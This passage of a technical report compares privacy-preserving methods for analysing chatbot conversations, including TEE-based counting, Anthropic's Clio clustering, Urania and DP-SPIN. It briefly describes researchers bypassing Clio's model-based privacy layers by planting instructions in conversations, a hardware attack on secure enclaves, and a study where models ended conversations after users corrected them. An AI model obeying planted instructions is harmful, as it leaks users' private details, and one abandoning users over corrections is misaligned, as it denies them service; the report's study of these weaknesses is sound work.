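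If an analyst asks which recordings feature a certain named woman talking about her divorce, Gemma may well identify hers. The count then goes from 0 to 1, and the noise hides the difference. This works because each recording can affect only its own contribution to the count. The system runs Gemma on one upload at a time, resets it in between, and caps how much each upload can add to the totals.

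The cap can leak information too. An analyst may not know how many categories a typical recording falls into, so the system uses part of the data to estimate the 83rd percentile of that number and sets the cap there. Cheu and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit this step if it had no noise. The attacker mixes Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, of which 82 fall into one category and 17 fall into two. The 83rd percentile is then 1 if Alice's upload falls into one category, and 2 if it also falls into an embarrassing second one. The system therefore also adds noise to this estimate, and uses separate uploads for estimating the cap and for the final count.

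An analyst can't keep querying the same recordings. The access policy limits how often the system may use an upload, and in Cheu and colleagues' example, the limit is once. If a histogram shows a surprising amount of frustration, the analyst has to run the follow-up query on new recordings. The analyst also can't open a recording to see what went wrong.

### Scoring the on-device model

Developers can also use the prompt to grade summaries. A rater model inside the TEE could read a transcript and the phone's summary of it, and judge whether the summary was accurate. The histogram would then show how many summaries received each grade. Developers could compare the grades before and after an update to check a fix on real recordings, even though those recordings have no answer key.

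The rater will make mistakes, though, and nobody can look at the recordings to see how many. Google would have to measure the rater's accuracy on other recordings and assume it is the same on these. Lagzdin and Ramage say the system can do automatic rating but give no results from it. In June 2026, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) still listed detailed rating among the analyses that faster hardware would make possible.

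Tandon reported that the production system ran only on ordinary processors, with the same small Gemma model, and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. Speed and memory were serious obstacles to using models with more than 20 billion parameters. A small model can easily assign a topic label, but judging whether a long technical answer is correct is much harder and closer to what a developer needs.

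### Weaknesses in the hardware

All of this depends on TEEs keeping their contents secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD and also undermines Nvidia's. The attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot, and must also take control of the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, and SecurityWeek reports that the device costs under $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope.

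That position is less reassuring when the TEE is meant to keep out the operator itself. Google has physical access to the machines that process the Recorder transcripts, which is the hardest part of TEE.fail for an outsider to get. Users have to trust that Google won't attack its own TEEs, though nothing suggests that it has. Cheu and colleagues add that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted message or the time a program takes to process it.

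Google has since added a second layer of protection. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a design in which each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server can add the messages up without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold the pieces needed to decrypt the total, which includes noise. No individual answer is readable on the server, even inside the TEE. Google plans to use this design to measure how well the on-device classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content.

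With the extra protection, the server can't run Gemma on the transcripts because it can't decrypt them, so each phone has to compute its own answer before sending anything.

### A few dozen companies instead of millions of phones

A company that hosts a large model can use it to analyze conversations on site. For example, a hospital that already runs a large model on its own machines can have it read the conversations there and send out only the counts. Secure aggregation can then combine these with other hospitals' counts without relying on a TEE. Google, by contrast, moves Recorder transcripts to a server because a model small enough for a phone gives worse answers and can slow the phone down.

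There are also enough users to protect individual staff. Forty banks, each with 3,000 chatbot users, have 120,000 users in total, slightly more than Google's system handles in a batch. Hiding the banks themselves is still much harder.

The same difference undermines Google's argument for letting the analyst change the question freely. A phone user can safely let Google choose the prompt because the guarantee covers everything that user contributes. But suppose the guarantee covers only a carmaker's individual engineers, and the developer has the carmaker's model check whether each conversation concerns an unannounced vehicle. The noise that protects each engineer would not hide a count in the thousands, so a company with this kind of guarantee would have to approve every question, or at least read every answer before it leaves the company.

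Participation also matters more in a small group. Recorder's histograms leave out everyone who kept the "Improve for everyone" setting off. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) notes that devices must also be online to contribute to federated training, which biases the results, and this would bias counts too. A phone maker can lose data from most of its users in these ways and still have millions left. If 30 of the 40 banks declined, the other ten might be the ones with the least sensitive work, and the developer would get no data from the deployments it already knew least about.

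### What an air-gapped site would need

An air-gapped site can't obtain a key from Google's key service, check a public log or answer a server's request, so it would have to do the whole analysis itself. The questions could arrive on physical media with a software update. The site's own model would answer them for each conversation, and a counting program would add noise and track the privacy budget. Someone would then read the report and carry it off the site.

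The closest published design is *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for models hosted on site in regulated industries. The software sorts queries into a fixed number of topics, K. For each query, it reports the true topic with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise reports a different topic chosen at random. It sends reports in batches of at least 1,000, does not send anything that would exceed the privacy budget, and never records the text of queries or answers in the reporting system.

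This design adds far more noise than such a site needs. With 20 topics and ε = 1, only about one report in eight would give the true topic. If 100 of 1,000 queries concerned children's doses, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 90, so a single batch could easily give an estimate of zero or less. Reducing the error to one percentage point would take about 80,000 reports. But the site, like the banks, already holds its users' queries, so it could count the true topics and add noise once, with a standard deviation of 1.4 if each user counted towards only one topic.

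Combining counts from several air-gapped sites is possible but slow. Staff could exchange masks in advance on physical media, and each site would then need to release only one masked file. If one file failed to arrive, the total would be meaningless until the other sites sent the information needed to remove the missing site's masks. For a few dozen sites, it may be simpler to have an industry body collect the noisy counts and pass on only their sum, if the sites trust it.

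Attestation would also serve a different purpose at an air-gapped site, where the customer runs the machine and the developer needs assurance that the totals are genuine. On Google's servers, it reassures phone users about the company that runs the machine. An air-gapped site could send a signed attestation with its report to show that it had run the agreed program. But the customer has the physical access needed for an attack like TEE.fail, and even a genuine attestation can't show that the program read all of the site's conversations.

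## Controlled tests of clustered conversation summaries

The systems in the previous section count answers to questions written in advance. Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights, can also find topics that nobody listed, by grouping similar conversations and describing each group. Tamkin and colleagues tested how accurate the groups were and how much private information they contained.

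### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Maria, a nurse on a children's ward in Leeds, asks Claude how much antibiotic syrup to give Tom, who is six and weighs 44 pounds. Claude misreads the weight as 44 kilograms and suggests more than twice the right dose. Maria spots the mistake, and Claude corrects it.

Clio first answers the facet questions about the conversation. An ordinary program can answer some of them, such as how many messages there were. The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, for the rest. Haiku might describe the user's overall request as "to calculate an antibiotic dose for a child from the child's weight". Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other proper nouns.

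The mix-up over pounds is already lost, because the question was about what Maria wanted. A facet about the assistant's mistakes might have kept it. Someone therefore has to ask about faults, though they don't have to name a specific one in advance.

Next, a small open model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so Maria's list is close to those of other summaries about children's doses, even if they use different words.

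A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It picks k starting points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the values of k it uses secret, because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go undetected.

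Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, names each group. It reads 50 random summaries from the group and 50 from just outside it to identify what sets the group apart. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Maria's group might be named "Calculate medication doses for children".

Thousands of cluster names are too many to read through, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories for them, removes duplicate categories, and assigns each cluster to the one that fits best. It repeats this until the top level has a manageable number of categories. An analyst can browse down through these categories, or colour the clusters by another facet to see, for example, where Claude refused most often.

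The upper levels can be too vague to be useful, and a customer that shared only its top level would tell the developer almost nothing. In Tamkin and colleagues' results from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, the category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" included one person's question about how to use less GPU capacity when training a language model and another's about which concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real".

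### Four layers of privacy protection

Clio has four safeguards, each meant to catch what the earlier ones miss.

1. Haiku's instructions tell it to leave private details out of the summary, so Maria, Tom and Leeds should all disappear.
2. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private details.
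4. Another model reads each finished name and description, and Clio removes those that still contain private information.

Of Clio's four privacy layers, only the minimum cluster size is a fixed rule. The other three depend on a language model following instructions, and Annamalai and colleagues later bypassed them by planting conversations that contained their own instructions. Anthropic turns off the second and fourth layers when its safety staff use Clio to look for abusive accounts.

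Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees such as differential privacy, but thought them difficult to apply to rich text. Adding a random number to a count can protect users because each user can change the count only by a limited amount. Random numbers can't be added to text, and there is no such limit on how much one conversation can change a sentence. For example, a single odd summary among the 50 might put a new phrase into the description.

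K-anonymity requires every released record to match at least k people. It works better for tables with columns such as age and postcode than for free text. URANIA, the 2025 system mentioned in the theory section, avoids this difficulty by adding noise before a model writes the text.

### How much private information got through

Tamkin and colleagues checked the safeguards by having a model score text from a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations at three stages. They treated a score of 3 or more as acceptable.

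| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a small group | A request for help with a résumé that includes personal details |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | Several thousand people | An invitation to visit the writer in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Somebody, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
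| 5 | Nobody | An explanation of lists and sets in Python |

About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After Haiku summarised them, the share fell to about 1.5%. No cluster description scored below 4, and almost all scored 5.

The researchers tested the scoring model on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which they had edited to include invented private details. The model was right 98% of the time, but its 2% error rate is larger than the 1.5% it was measuring. Some of that 1.5% could be false alarms, and the model could have missed other cases. The test examples were deliberately hard, so the model may have made fewer mistakes on ordinary text.

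Finding no private clusters is also only limited evidence that they are rare. If each cluster held about 100 conversations, as in Anthropic's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make only about 50 clusters. Finding no private clusters among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. An appendix to the same paper gives the sample size as 25,000 conversations, which would lower that upper limit to about 1.2%.

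The scale measures whether a reader could identify someone, not how sensitive the subject is. A conversation about severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 under the scoring model's instructions if nothing in it points to a particular person. The carmaker's summary about electric vans names no company, so it would probably also score 5, and this check would not have kept the van secret.

### How accurately Clio sorted conversations

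For the main accuracy test, Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude generated narrower topics within each category and wrote 19,476 conversations about them. Clio summarised and clustered these conversations without access to the categories. The researchers then had it assign each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

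Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, some of which overlapped. Tamkin and colleagues also think Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects made both the invented conversations and Clio's handling of them worse.

Giving Clio the list of categories made the task easier than it is in real use. The researchers also let Clio generate its own categories and judged the results by eye. Most were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

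The first set covered 15 languages, with roughly 1,300 conversations in each. Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian, and was around 94% in most languages. These figures are encouraging for a hospital whose staff don't write in English. But Claude wrote the Georgian conversations itself, and real users make spelling mistakes, use slang and switch languages halfway through, so accuracy on their conversations may be lower.

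The researchers also checked Haiku's summaries of 200 real conversations by hand. Half of the conversations were random and half had set off Anthropic's safety filters. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random ones and 98% of the flagged ones. Haiku did worst on long conversations with several topics, where it sometimes left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 183 clusters, about 3% of the conversations in each didn't clearly belong there.

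Errors of this size hardly affect a ranking of common topics, but they matter more when a developer is looking for faults. If a fault affects 1% of conversations and 7% of summaries are inaccurate, the inaccurate summaries outnumber the conversations with the fault.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Of this, $45 went to processing the conversations with Haiku, $3.75 to naming the clusters and 6 cents to building the hierarchy. The estimate assumed an average of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per conversation. Coding agent sessions can be far longer, and analysing 100,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each would have cost about $2,500.

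### What a test with known topics leaves out

The 94% figure measures how often Clio correctly identified the subject of a conversation, so a system could score 100% on this test without revealing any faults in the model. If Maria's conversation had been in the test and Clio had filed it under health, the researchers would have scored it as correct, even though that label doesn't show that the model confuses pounds with kilograms.

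The invented conversations were also tidier than real ones. Each of the 20 categories had nearly 1,000 conversations, whereas a new fault may appear in only a few dozen. Each conversation came from one narrow topic, while Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of real Claude conversations cover several. Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, so a fault in a side question may not appear anywhere in its output.

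In the same appendix, Anthropic warns readers not to cite the 2024 accuracy figures as evidence of accuracy on facets about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, because the tests didn't cover them. The tests did check one judgement, how harmful a conversation looked on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude's scores ranked conversations much as human reviewers did, with a correlation of 0.84. Agreement on harmfulness doesn't show that Claude can judge, for example, whether an antibiotic dose is correct.

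If a facet asks what the assistant did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a correct answer that the model labels "overconfidence" because it contained no hedging. Clio's instructions for naming clusters also favour names that clearly describe harm. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option, or first using a separate classifier to pick out problem conversations.

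Clusters are also a poor way to check whether a fix worked. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a cluster on children's doses could shrink from 400 conversations to 300 just because the boundaries moved. Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to report, so a small group of dosing errors could end up under a name that describes something else. Anthropic recommends counting with a question that has fixed answers, such as "Did the user correct a unit of measurement?", and treats open-ended clusters as a way to explain the counts.

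During a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, the wording of some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the categories. But when a hospital analyses its own conversations, its staff can read a sample from each cluster, check whether the description fits, and send the developer the error rate along with the results.

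Researchers could better test whether the clusters reveal unknown failures by hiding 60 conversations containing the pounds error among 5,000 ordinary ones, then giving the clusters to an analyst who doesn't know what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues didn't run a test like this, but they acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

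### Running the method on the customer's own machines

The method does not require Anthropic's servers. The embedding model is free to download, and k-means is ordinary software. The remaining steps can use the language model that a self-hosting customer already runs.

Programmers have already built open versions, such as jxnl's *Kura*, a library whose licence lets companies use and change it freely. Its documentation shows it sorting 190 programming conversations into a hierarchy in about 22 seconds. The sample output lists groups as small as 10 conversations, and the sample program doesn't check descriptions for private details. A hospital would have to add a minimum group size and a privacy check before sharing anything.

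In *Show HN*, a post on a programmers' forum, Phylliida (2025) announced another version, designed for models that run on the user's own computer. Phylliida had used it on about 400,000 WildChat conversations with Qwen 3 8B, an open model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. This shows that the method can handle a large organisation's traffic without an outside service. The work didn't test whether the results would be safe to share, because Phylliida was analysing public data, cared little about privacy, and let readers open the individual conversations.

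The tool, OpenClio, has also helped researchers find behaviour they hadn't expected. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models a way to end conversations and studied when the models used it. They used OpenClio to help sort 8,319 WildChat conversations that a small Qwen model had left. Along with the harmful requests and abusive users they expected, they found conversations that the model left after a user had corrected its mistake.

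That is close to what a developer would want from a closed deployment. But Ensign and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were studying and could read every conversation. A developer that received only the cluster names would have had something to investigate but no transcripts to use in explaining it.

Ensign and colleagues' data also shows why a minimum cluster size has to count people rather than conversations. WildChat contains 728 conversations about fish dying from farts, and they think a single user probably wrote them all. With a minimum of 50 conversations, that person's interest would have appeared as a trend. Clio's rule would drop the cluster if the user had only one account.

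### What a smaller model loses

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 94% test with a small open model. In the closest comparison, Annamalai and colleagues rebuilt Clio with three families of open models and with Claude, using a single data-centre graphics chip. Before attacking the system, they had each family's small model summarise 100 invented medical conversations and counted how many summaries still contained each kind of detail.

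| Model that wrote the summaries | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 44% | 63% | 92% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2% | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 53% | 27% | 49% |

Qwen kept the most detail on every measure, while Gemma removed ages far more reliably than Claude. Local models therefore don't always protect privacy worse than Claude, and a customer would have to test the one it planned to use. Anthropic had written the instructions for Claude, so rewriting them for Qwen might help it remove more. With only 100 conversations, differences of a few points mean little.

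A low figure in the table can reflect a less useful summary. Leaving out the symptoms protects the patient better, but the developer then learns less about which medical questions the model handles badly. Annamalai and colleagues didn't measure how useful the summaries were, but they found one case in which Qwen's summary named a different disease from the one in the conversation.

Other studies suggest that weaker summarisers mostly leave things out. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) scored GPT-5 at 81.7% for completeness and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at 68.9%. Their scores for faithfulness, which means stating only what the conversation supports, were much closer, at 96.4% and 93.9%. On healthcare conversations, Qwen3-235B scored 78.9% for completeness, 12 points below GPT-5 but only slightly below Google's closed model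 Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 80.2%.

Much smaller models also have trouble describing the same thing consistently. *A Hybrid Supervised-LLM Pipeline for Actionable Suggestion Mining in Unstructured Customer Reviews* (2026) tested locally run models for extracting and grouping customers' suggestions. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters, about a sixteenth the size of the one Phylliida used, gave vague or incomplete suggestions even after extra training. It also reworded similar suggestions so differently that the groups became less coherent. In a usage report, this could split conversations about one fault into groups too small to report.

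Dividing the work into steps can make up for part of the difference between small open models and commercial ones. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), models extracted facts from a meeting and verified them before writing the summary. This reduced invented statements for all four models tested and narrowed the gap between the two small open models and the two commercial ones. The extra steps take more computing time, but a weekly report doesn't have to be produced quickly, and a hospital could generate it at night when fewer staff are using the model.

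## Controlled tests of summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Three of Clio's four privacy layers depend on language models following instructions. Google's Urania also groups conversations and describes each group, but the model that writes the descriptions receives only keywords, not the conversations or summaries of them. The system adds noise before choosing the keywords. Liu and colleagues present Urania as the first system to summarise chatbot conversations with a guarantee of differential privacy.

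### How Urania writes a summary

Suppose a hospital runs Urania on a month of its nurses' conversations.

1. A language model sums up each conversation in at most 20 words, and an embedding model turns that summary into a list of numbers, as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means looks for the centres of the groups. It adds noise to limit how far any one conversation can shift them, and it releases only the centres. The system then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre without revealing the assignments.
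3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops the groups that fall below a threshold.
4. In each remaining group, a language model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes a title and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

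The nurses' questions about children's doses might reach the last step as the keywords "medication", "children" and "dosage". If noise lets an empty group past the threshold, Urania gives it random keywords, so a report could in principle describe a topic that nobody raised. A high threshold makes this very unlikely.

The centres, the sizes and the keywords each have their own ε, and the total is their sum. Each conversation belongs to only one group, so the ε for the keyword step counts only once toward the total, however many groups there are. Writing the description adds nothing to the total, because it is post-processing of the noisy results.

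Language models still read private text in the first and fourth steps, where they can make mistakes or follow instructions planted in a conversation. But a conversation can change only its own list of numbers and five keywords, and the noise accounts for changes of that size.

The list of 200 keywords can itself leak information if it comes from private conversations. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of making it:

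- A word-frequency formula picks out words that are common in one conversation but unusual in the rest.
- A language model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation.
- A language model builds the list from WildChat, which is public, so this uses up no ε.
- A language model starts from the WildChat list and adds keywords from private conversations only where it needs them.

Whenever keywords come from private conversations, a noisy threshold removes those that too few conversations share.

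A name that occurs in a single conversation has almost no chance of getting onto the list (at most δ). Readers can also draw conclusions from which ordinary keywords appear, and how much they can learn that way depends on ε. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) therefore overstates the protection when it says the design makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, even if someone plants instructions.

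### How many topics survived

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, another public collection of chatbot conversations, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. Clio's code isn't public, so they wrote a simplified version called Simple-Clio, with about 150 conversations per group and no privacy guarantee. They then measured the share of topics in Simple-Clio's summaries that also appeared in Urania's. The ε totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

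| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No guarantee | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

With a total ε of 17, including one conversation could make a given report up to 24 million times as likely. The strongest privacy setting, with an ε of 5, lost more than 90% of the topics. That ε was still well above 1, the value Near and Darais call conservative.

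Much of the loss came from the clustering. As ε fell, private k-means produced fewer usable centres, and some were so far from the data that no conversation was nearest to them. The number of groups dropped from about 3,700 to 300.

The first step down, from 17 to 14, reduced the number of groups by only 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they can't identify which ones from their test. A hospital therefore couldn't use the test to find out whether it would lose its specialised medical questions before its routine letters.

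Coverage also depended on the keyword list. With the same ε for clustering and keywords as in the 46% row, the list a language model suggested raised coverage to 59%. The public list reached 51% without using any ε of its own. A developer could send every customer a public list, but it might lack words for work that only one customer does.

### What the summaries left out

One person in the test data asked how to extract the last character of a file and convert it to hexadecimal. Simple-Clio put this request under "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests", and Urania put it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". When somebody asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania's title was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues point out that a word like "Russian" may not be on the keyword list. That title would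 not help a developer investigating why the model's Russian was poor.

Language models acting as judges still preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time. Knop and Liu suggest that relying on frequent keywords makes summaries more concise and focused. But when a model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4, so the judges were mostly choosing between two poor descriptions. The tests included no human readers, and Liu and colleagues think people might have been more aware of the missing detail.

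The loss also did not show up in a measure of semantic similarity, which compared each Urania summary with the closest one from Simple-Clio. Similarity was highest at the strongest privacy setting, where Urania covered 8% of topics. A few broad summaries can score well on this measure because it does not penalize omissions.

A less common problem can also disappear inside a group that survives. Each conversation can add to five keyword counts, so at a keyword ε of 1 the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 7. Across 200 keywords, the largest amount that noise adds to a count is typically around 25. If 150 conversations concern children's doses and the keyword "pounds" fits 15 of them, a keyword that fits none could easily take its place.

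### The privacy test

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect one person's conversation in the output. They invented 99 ordinary conversations and a sensitive one about health, then ran the systems 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. A simple detector guessed whether a run had included the sensitive conversation, based on how closely any of the summaries resembled it.

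Knop and Liu scored the detector by how often it would rank a run with the conversation above a run without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. They conclude that Urania offers significantly stronger protection. But with 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Simple-Clio also lacks Clio's instructions to leave out private details and its final privacy check, so 0.58 isn't a fair score for Clio.

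The case for Urania's privacy therefore depends on the proof, which guarantees very little at ε = 21. Such a simple detector can't measure how much a determined attacker would learn, so Annamalai and colleagues' later attack on Urania, at ε = 25 and 50, matters more.

Knop and Liu describe ε as a limit on a single user's contributions, but the proof only establishes protection for each conversation separately. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

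### Measuring a fixed list of concepts

Razeghi's 2026 system, DP-SPIN, offers such protection. It measures how much of a collection concerns each concept on a list built from other data, and doesn't search for groups.

The system gives each text a total weight of at most 1, divided among no more than three concepts. In Razeghi's example, a complaint about a credit account that somebody else opened adds 0.58 to "information belongs to someone else", 0.27 to a concept about failed investigations and 0.15 to one about debts the customer doesn't owe. The system sums the weights for each concept, adds noise to the totals, and publishes the ten largest. Razeghi calls the result a semantic plan.

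A language model then writes the report from the plan, and an ordinary program checks the draft. The program rejects any draft that mentions a concept outside the plan or gives a number or comparison the plan doesn't support. If every attempt fails, the system fills in a template instead. The program can't check whether the plan describes the texts correctly, because it has no access to them.

To protect whole users, the system adds up everything one person contributed and scales the total down if it exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, someone with 50 conversations has no more influence than someone with one. The same noise then protects the person's entire record in that report.

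The scaling can hide a fault that heavy users encounter only occasionally. Suppose 100 nurses each have 50 conversations, two of which involve a mix-up of units, and every conversation counts towards a single concept. The mix-up occurs in 200 conversations, but its scaled total is only 4. At ε = 1, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 makes that total unreliable. A separate count of the nurses affected would be near 100 with the same noise, so a customer that already knows about the fault should count people.

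Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator and on reviews from Amazon and Yelp. The version that added noise to every total worked well. With user-level protection on the reviews, the ten concepts it chose carried nearly all the weight of the true top ten at every ε tested. A version that first selected ten concepts privately and then measured only those did worse when ε was small.

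The texts suited the method, but none were chatbot conversations. The regulator already sorts complaints by product and issue, and those categories supplied a list of 200 concepts. For the beauty products, Razeghi took 46 phrases such as "pump dispenser" from a separate set of reviews.

At ε = 1, a language model scored reports about the complaints on a scale from 1 to 5. It compared each report only with the noisy data the report was based on, so the scores don't measure how well the report matched the complaints.

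| Method | Faithfulness | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SPIN | 4.67 | 3.67 |
| Imitation of Urania with public keywords | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Noisy table of the regulator's own categories | 5.00 | 4.00 |

Each figure is an average over three reports. The imitation of Urania used only ten groups and matched keywords by spelling, so its score doesn't show how well Urania itself would do. The plain table did at least as well as both more elaborate systems, which suggests that a customer with a good set of categories should try simple noisy counts first.

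Razeghi also inserted artificial records that matched a concept already on the list. With only a few of these records, the concept rarely appeared among the ten published, partly because the report includes only ten. It generally appeared more often as Razeghi added more records. When the system adds noise to every total, publishing all 200 would use no more ε than publishing ten, so a developer looking for less common faults could ask for the whole table.

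### Synthetic conversations

Synthetic text might come closer than keywords and totals to showing a developer what went wrong in an exchange. Under a guarantee of differential privacy, a model produces invented conversations that resemble the private ones, and the developer can read and search them freely.

The usual method is to train a language model further on the private text, then have it write new text. During training, a technique called DP-SGD limits how much each example can change the model at each step and adds noise. Another method, Private Evolution, needs no training: a public model writes candidates, the system compares them with the private text, and the closest matches serve as examples for the next round. Apple's polls about invented emails work much the same way.

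Synthetic text often scores well on older tests, but Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContinuousBench* that many of those tests are too easy. In one common test, a model trains on synthetic film reviews and then judges whether real reviews are positive. Modern models can do this without extra training, so a high score doesn't show that the synthetic reviews preserved any information from the private ones.

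Their own test uses facts that can't have been in the model's training data. They generated articles about fictional creatures called Geminon, and each tested fact appeared in about 200 of them. In one article, for example, the creature Boreling is an ice type. They also collected recent news stories, with questions whose answers appeared in at least 200 articles. A model produced synthetic text from each collection. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on that text and had it answer the questions.

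Synthetic text generated without privacy protection passed on a substantial amount of the knowledge, but text from the best current differentially private methods generally did not, even at ε = 100, which offers no meaningful protection. Models trained on text from Private Evolution did no better than random guessing.

The training methods cause this loss, which the definition of differential privacy doesn't require. At ε = 1, the noise is small relative to a count of 200 articles, and even an unlisted topic of that size would pass the threshold, so a simple table could report facts that the training methods lose. A person reading the synthetic text might still notice a pattern that a small model failed to learn, but *ContinuousBench* gives little reason to rely on the details.

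Synthetic text is especially poor on technical subjects. *SynBench* (2025) reports that quality falls markedly as subjects become more complex, particularly in fields that are scarce in the model's original training data. Generating extra text and filtering out the poor examples recovers some of the lost quality. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025) compared real and synthetic text on a standard measure of overall resemblance, and the scores were close to zero in every field. The mix of named things, such as diseases and drugs, differed most from the originals in two medical collections. One synthetic sample at ε = 0.5 begins "I have had a few side effects", which sounds natural but would give a developer almost no information.

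### Synthetic text from many organisations

If the conversations belong to many customers, those customers have to produce the synthetic text together. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that the standard training method is hard to apply when each participant has to update a large language model. Many systems therefore send participants candidate texts and collect noisy votes on which ones most resemble their local data. *POPri* (2025) uses this feedback to train the model that writes the candidates, because a model often learns less from examples in a prompt than from training.

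In *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Gounley and Hanson (2026) combine training and voting. Organisations with powerful computers train a shared model on their own text, and the model writes candidate texts. The other organisations vote on these in a single round.

One experiment used medical abstracts divided among 20 simulated organisations, each holding 2,250. A classifier trained on synthetic abstracts was then tested on whether it could recognise the subject of real ones.

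| Source of the synthetic abstracts | Accuracy, chemicals and drugs | Accuracy, healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, no private data | 65% | 54% |
| One organisation trains, ε = 8 | 62% | 59% |
| One trains and 19 vote, ε = 8 | 80% | 74% |
| Eight train and 12 vote, ε = 8 | 84% | 74% |
| Eight train, no noise or voting | 88% | 75% |

Training at one organisation helped little, and for chemicals and drugs it gave worse results than using no private data. Adding votes from the other 19 organisations improved results a lot, which is encouraging for customers whose machines can run a model but not train one. Voting also helped in a test with restaurant and business reviews from 100 simulated organisations, though usually by less.

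But these classifiers only had to recognise broad subjects such as "chemicals and drugs". A synthetic abstract can help with that even if it gets every drug's effects wrong. The organisations also agree on the categories in advance, so the method can't reveal a subject that nobody listed.

Wang and colleagues protect each text separately, so neither a person with many texts nor a whole organisation gets the full guarantee. Each participant also submits a noisy count of its texts in each category, and these counts would still reveal the carmaker's interest in batteries.

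### What a developer could do with the invented text

Good synthetic conversations would help most with diagnosing errors. A developer could read 20 examples of the dosing error and notice that the weights were all in pounds. Current methods probably can't produce examples that good. If they lose a fact that 200 articles state outright, they are unlikely to preserve the link between pounds and wrong doses in a few dozen conversations, and even less likely to preserve a single lethal answer.

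Checking a fix is a more realistic use of synthetic text, because the text only has to resemble users' questions. The developer could put the same synthetic questions to the old and new models and compare the doses. It might also find unforeseen faults this way, because the models would run on its own machines, where staff can read the whole exchange.

This works only if the questions contain whatever triggers the fault. Weights in pounds might be more likely than a specific fact to remain in the summaries if many of the hospital's records use pounds, but none of these experiments tested that.

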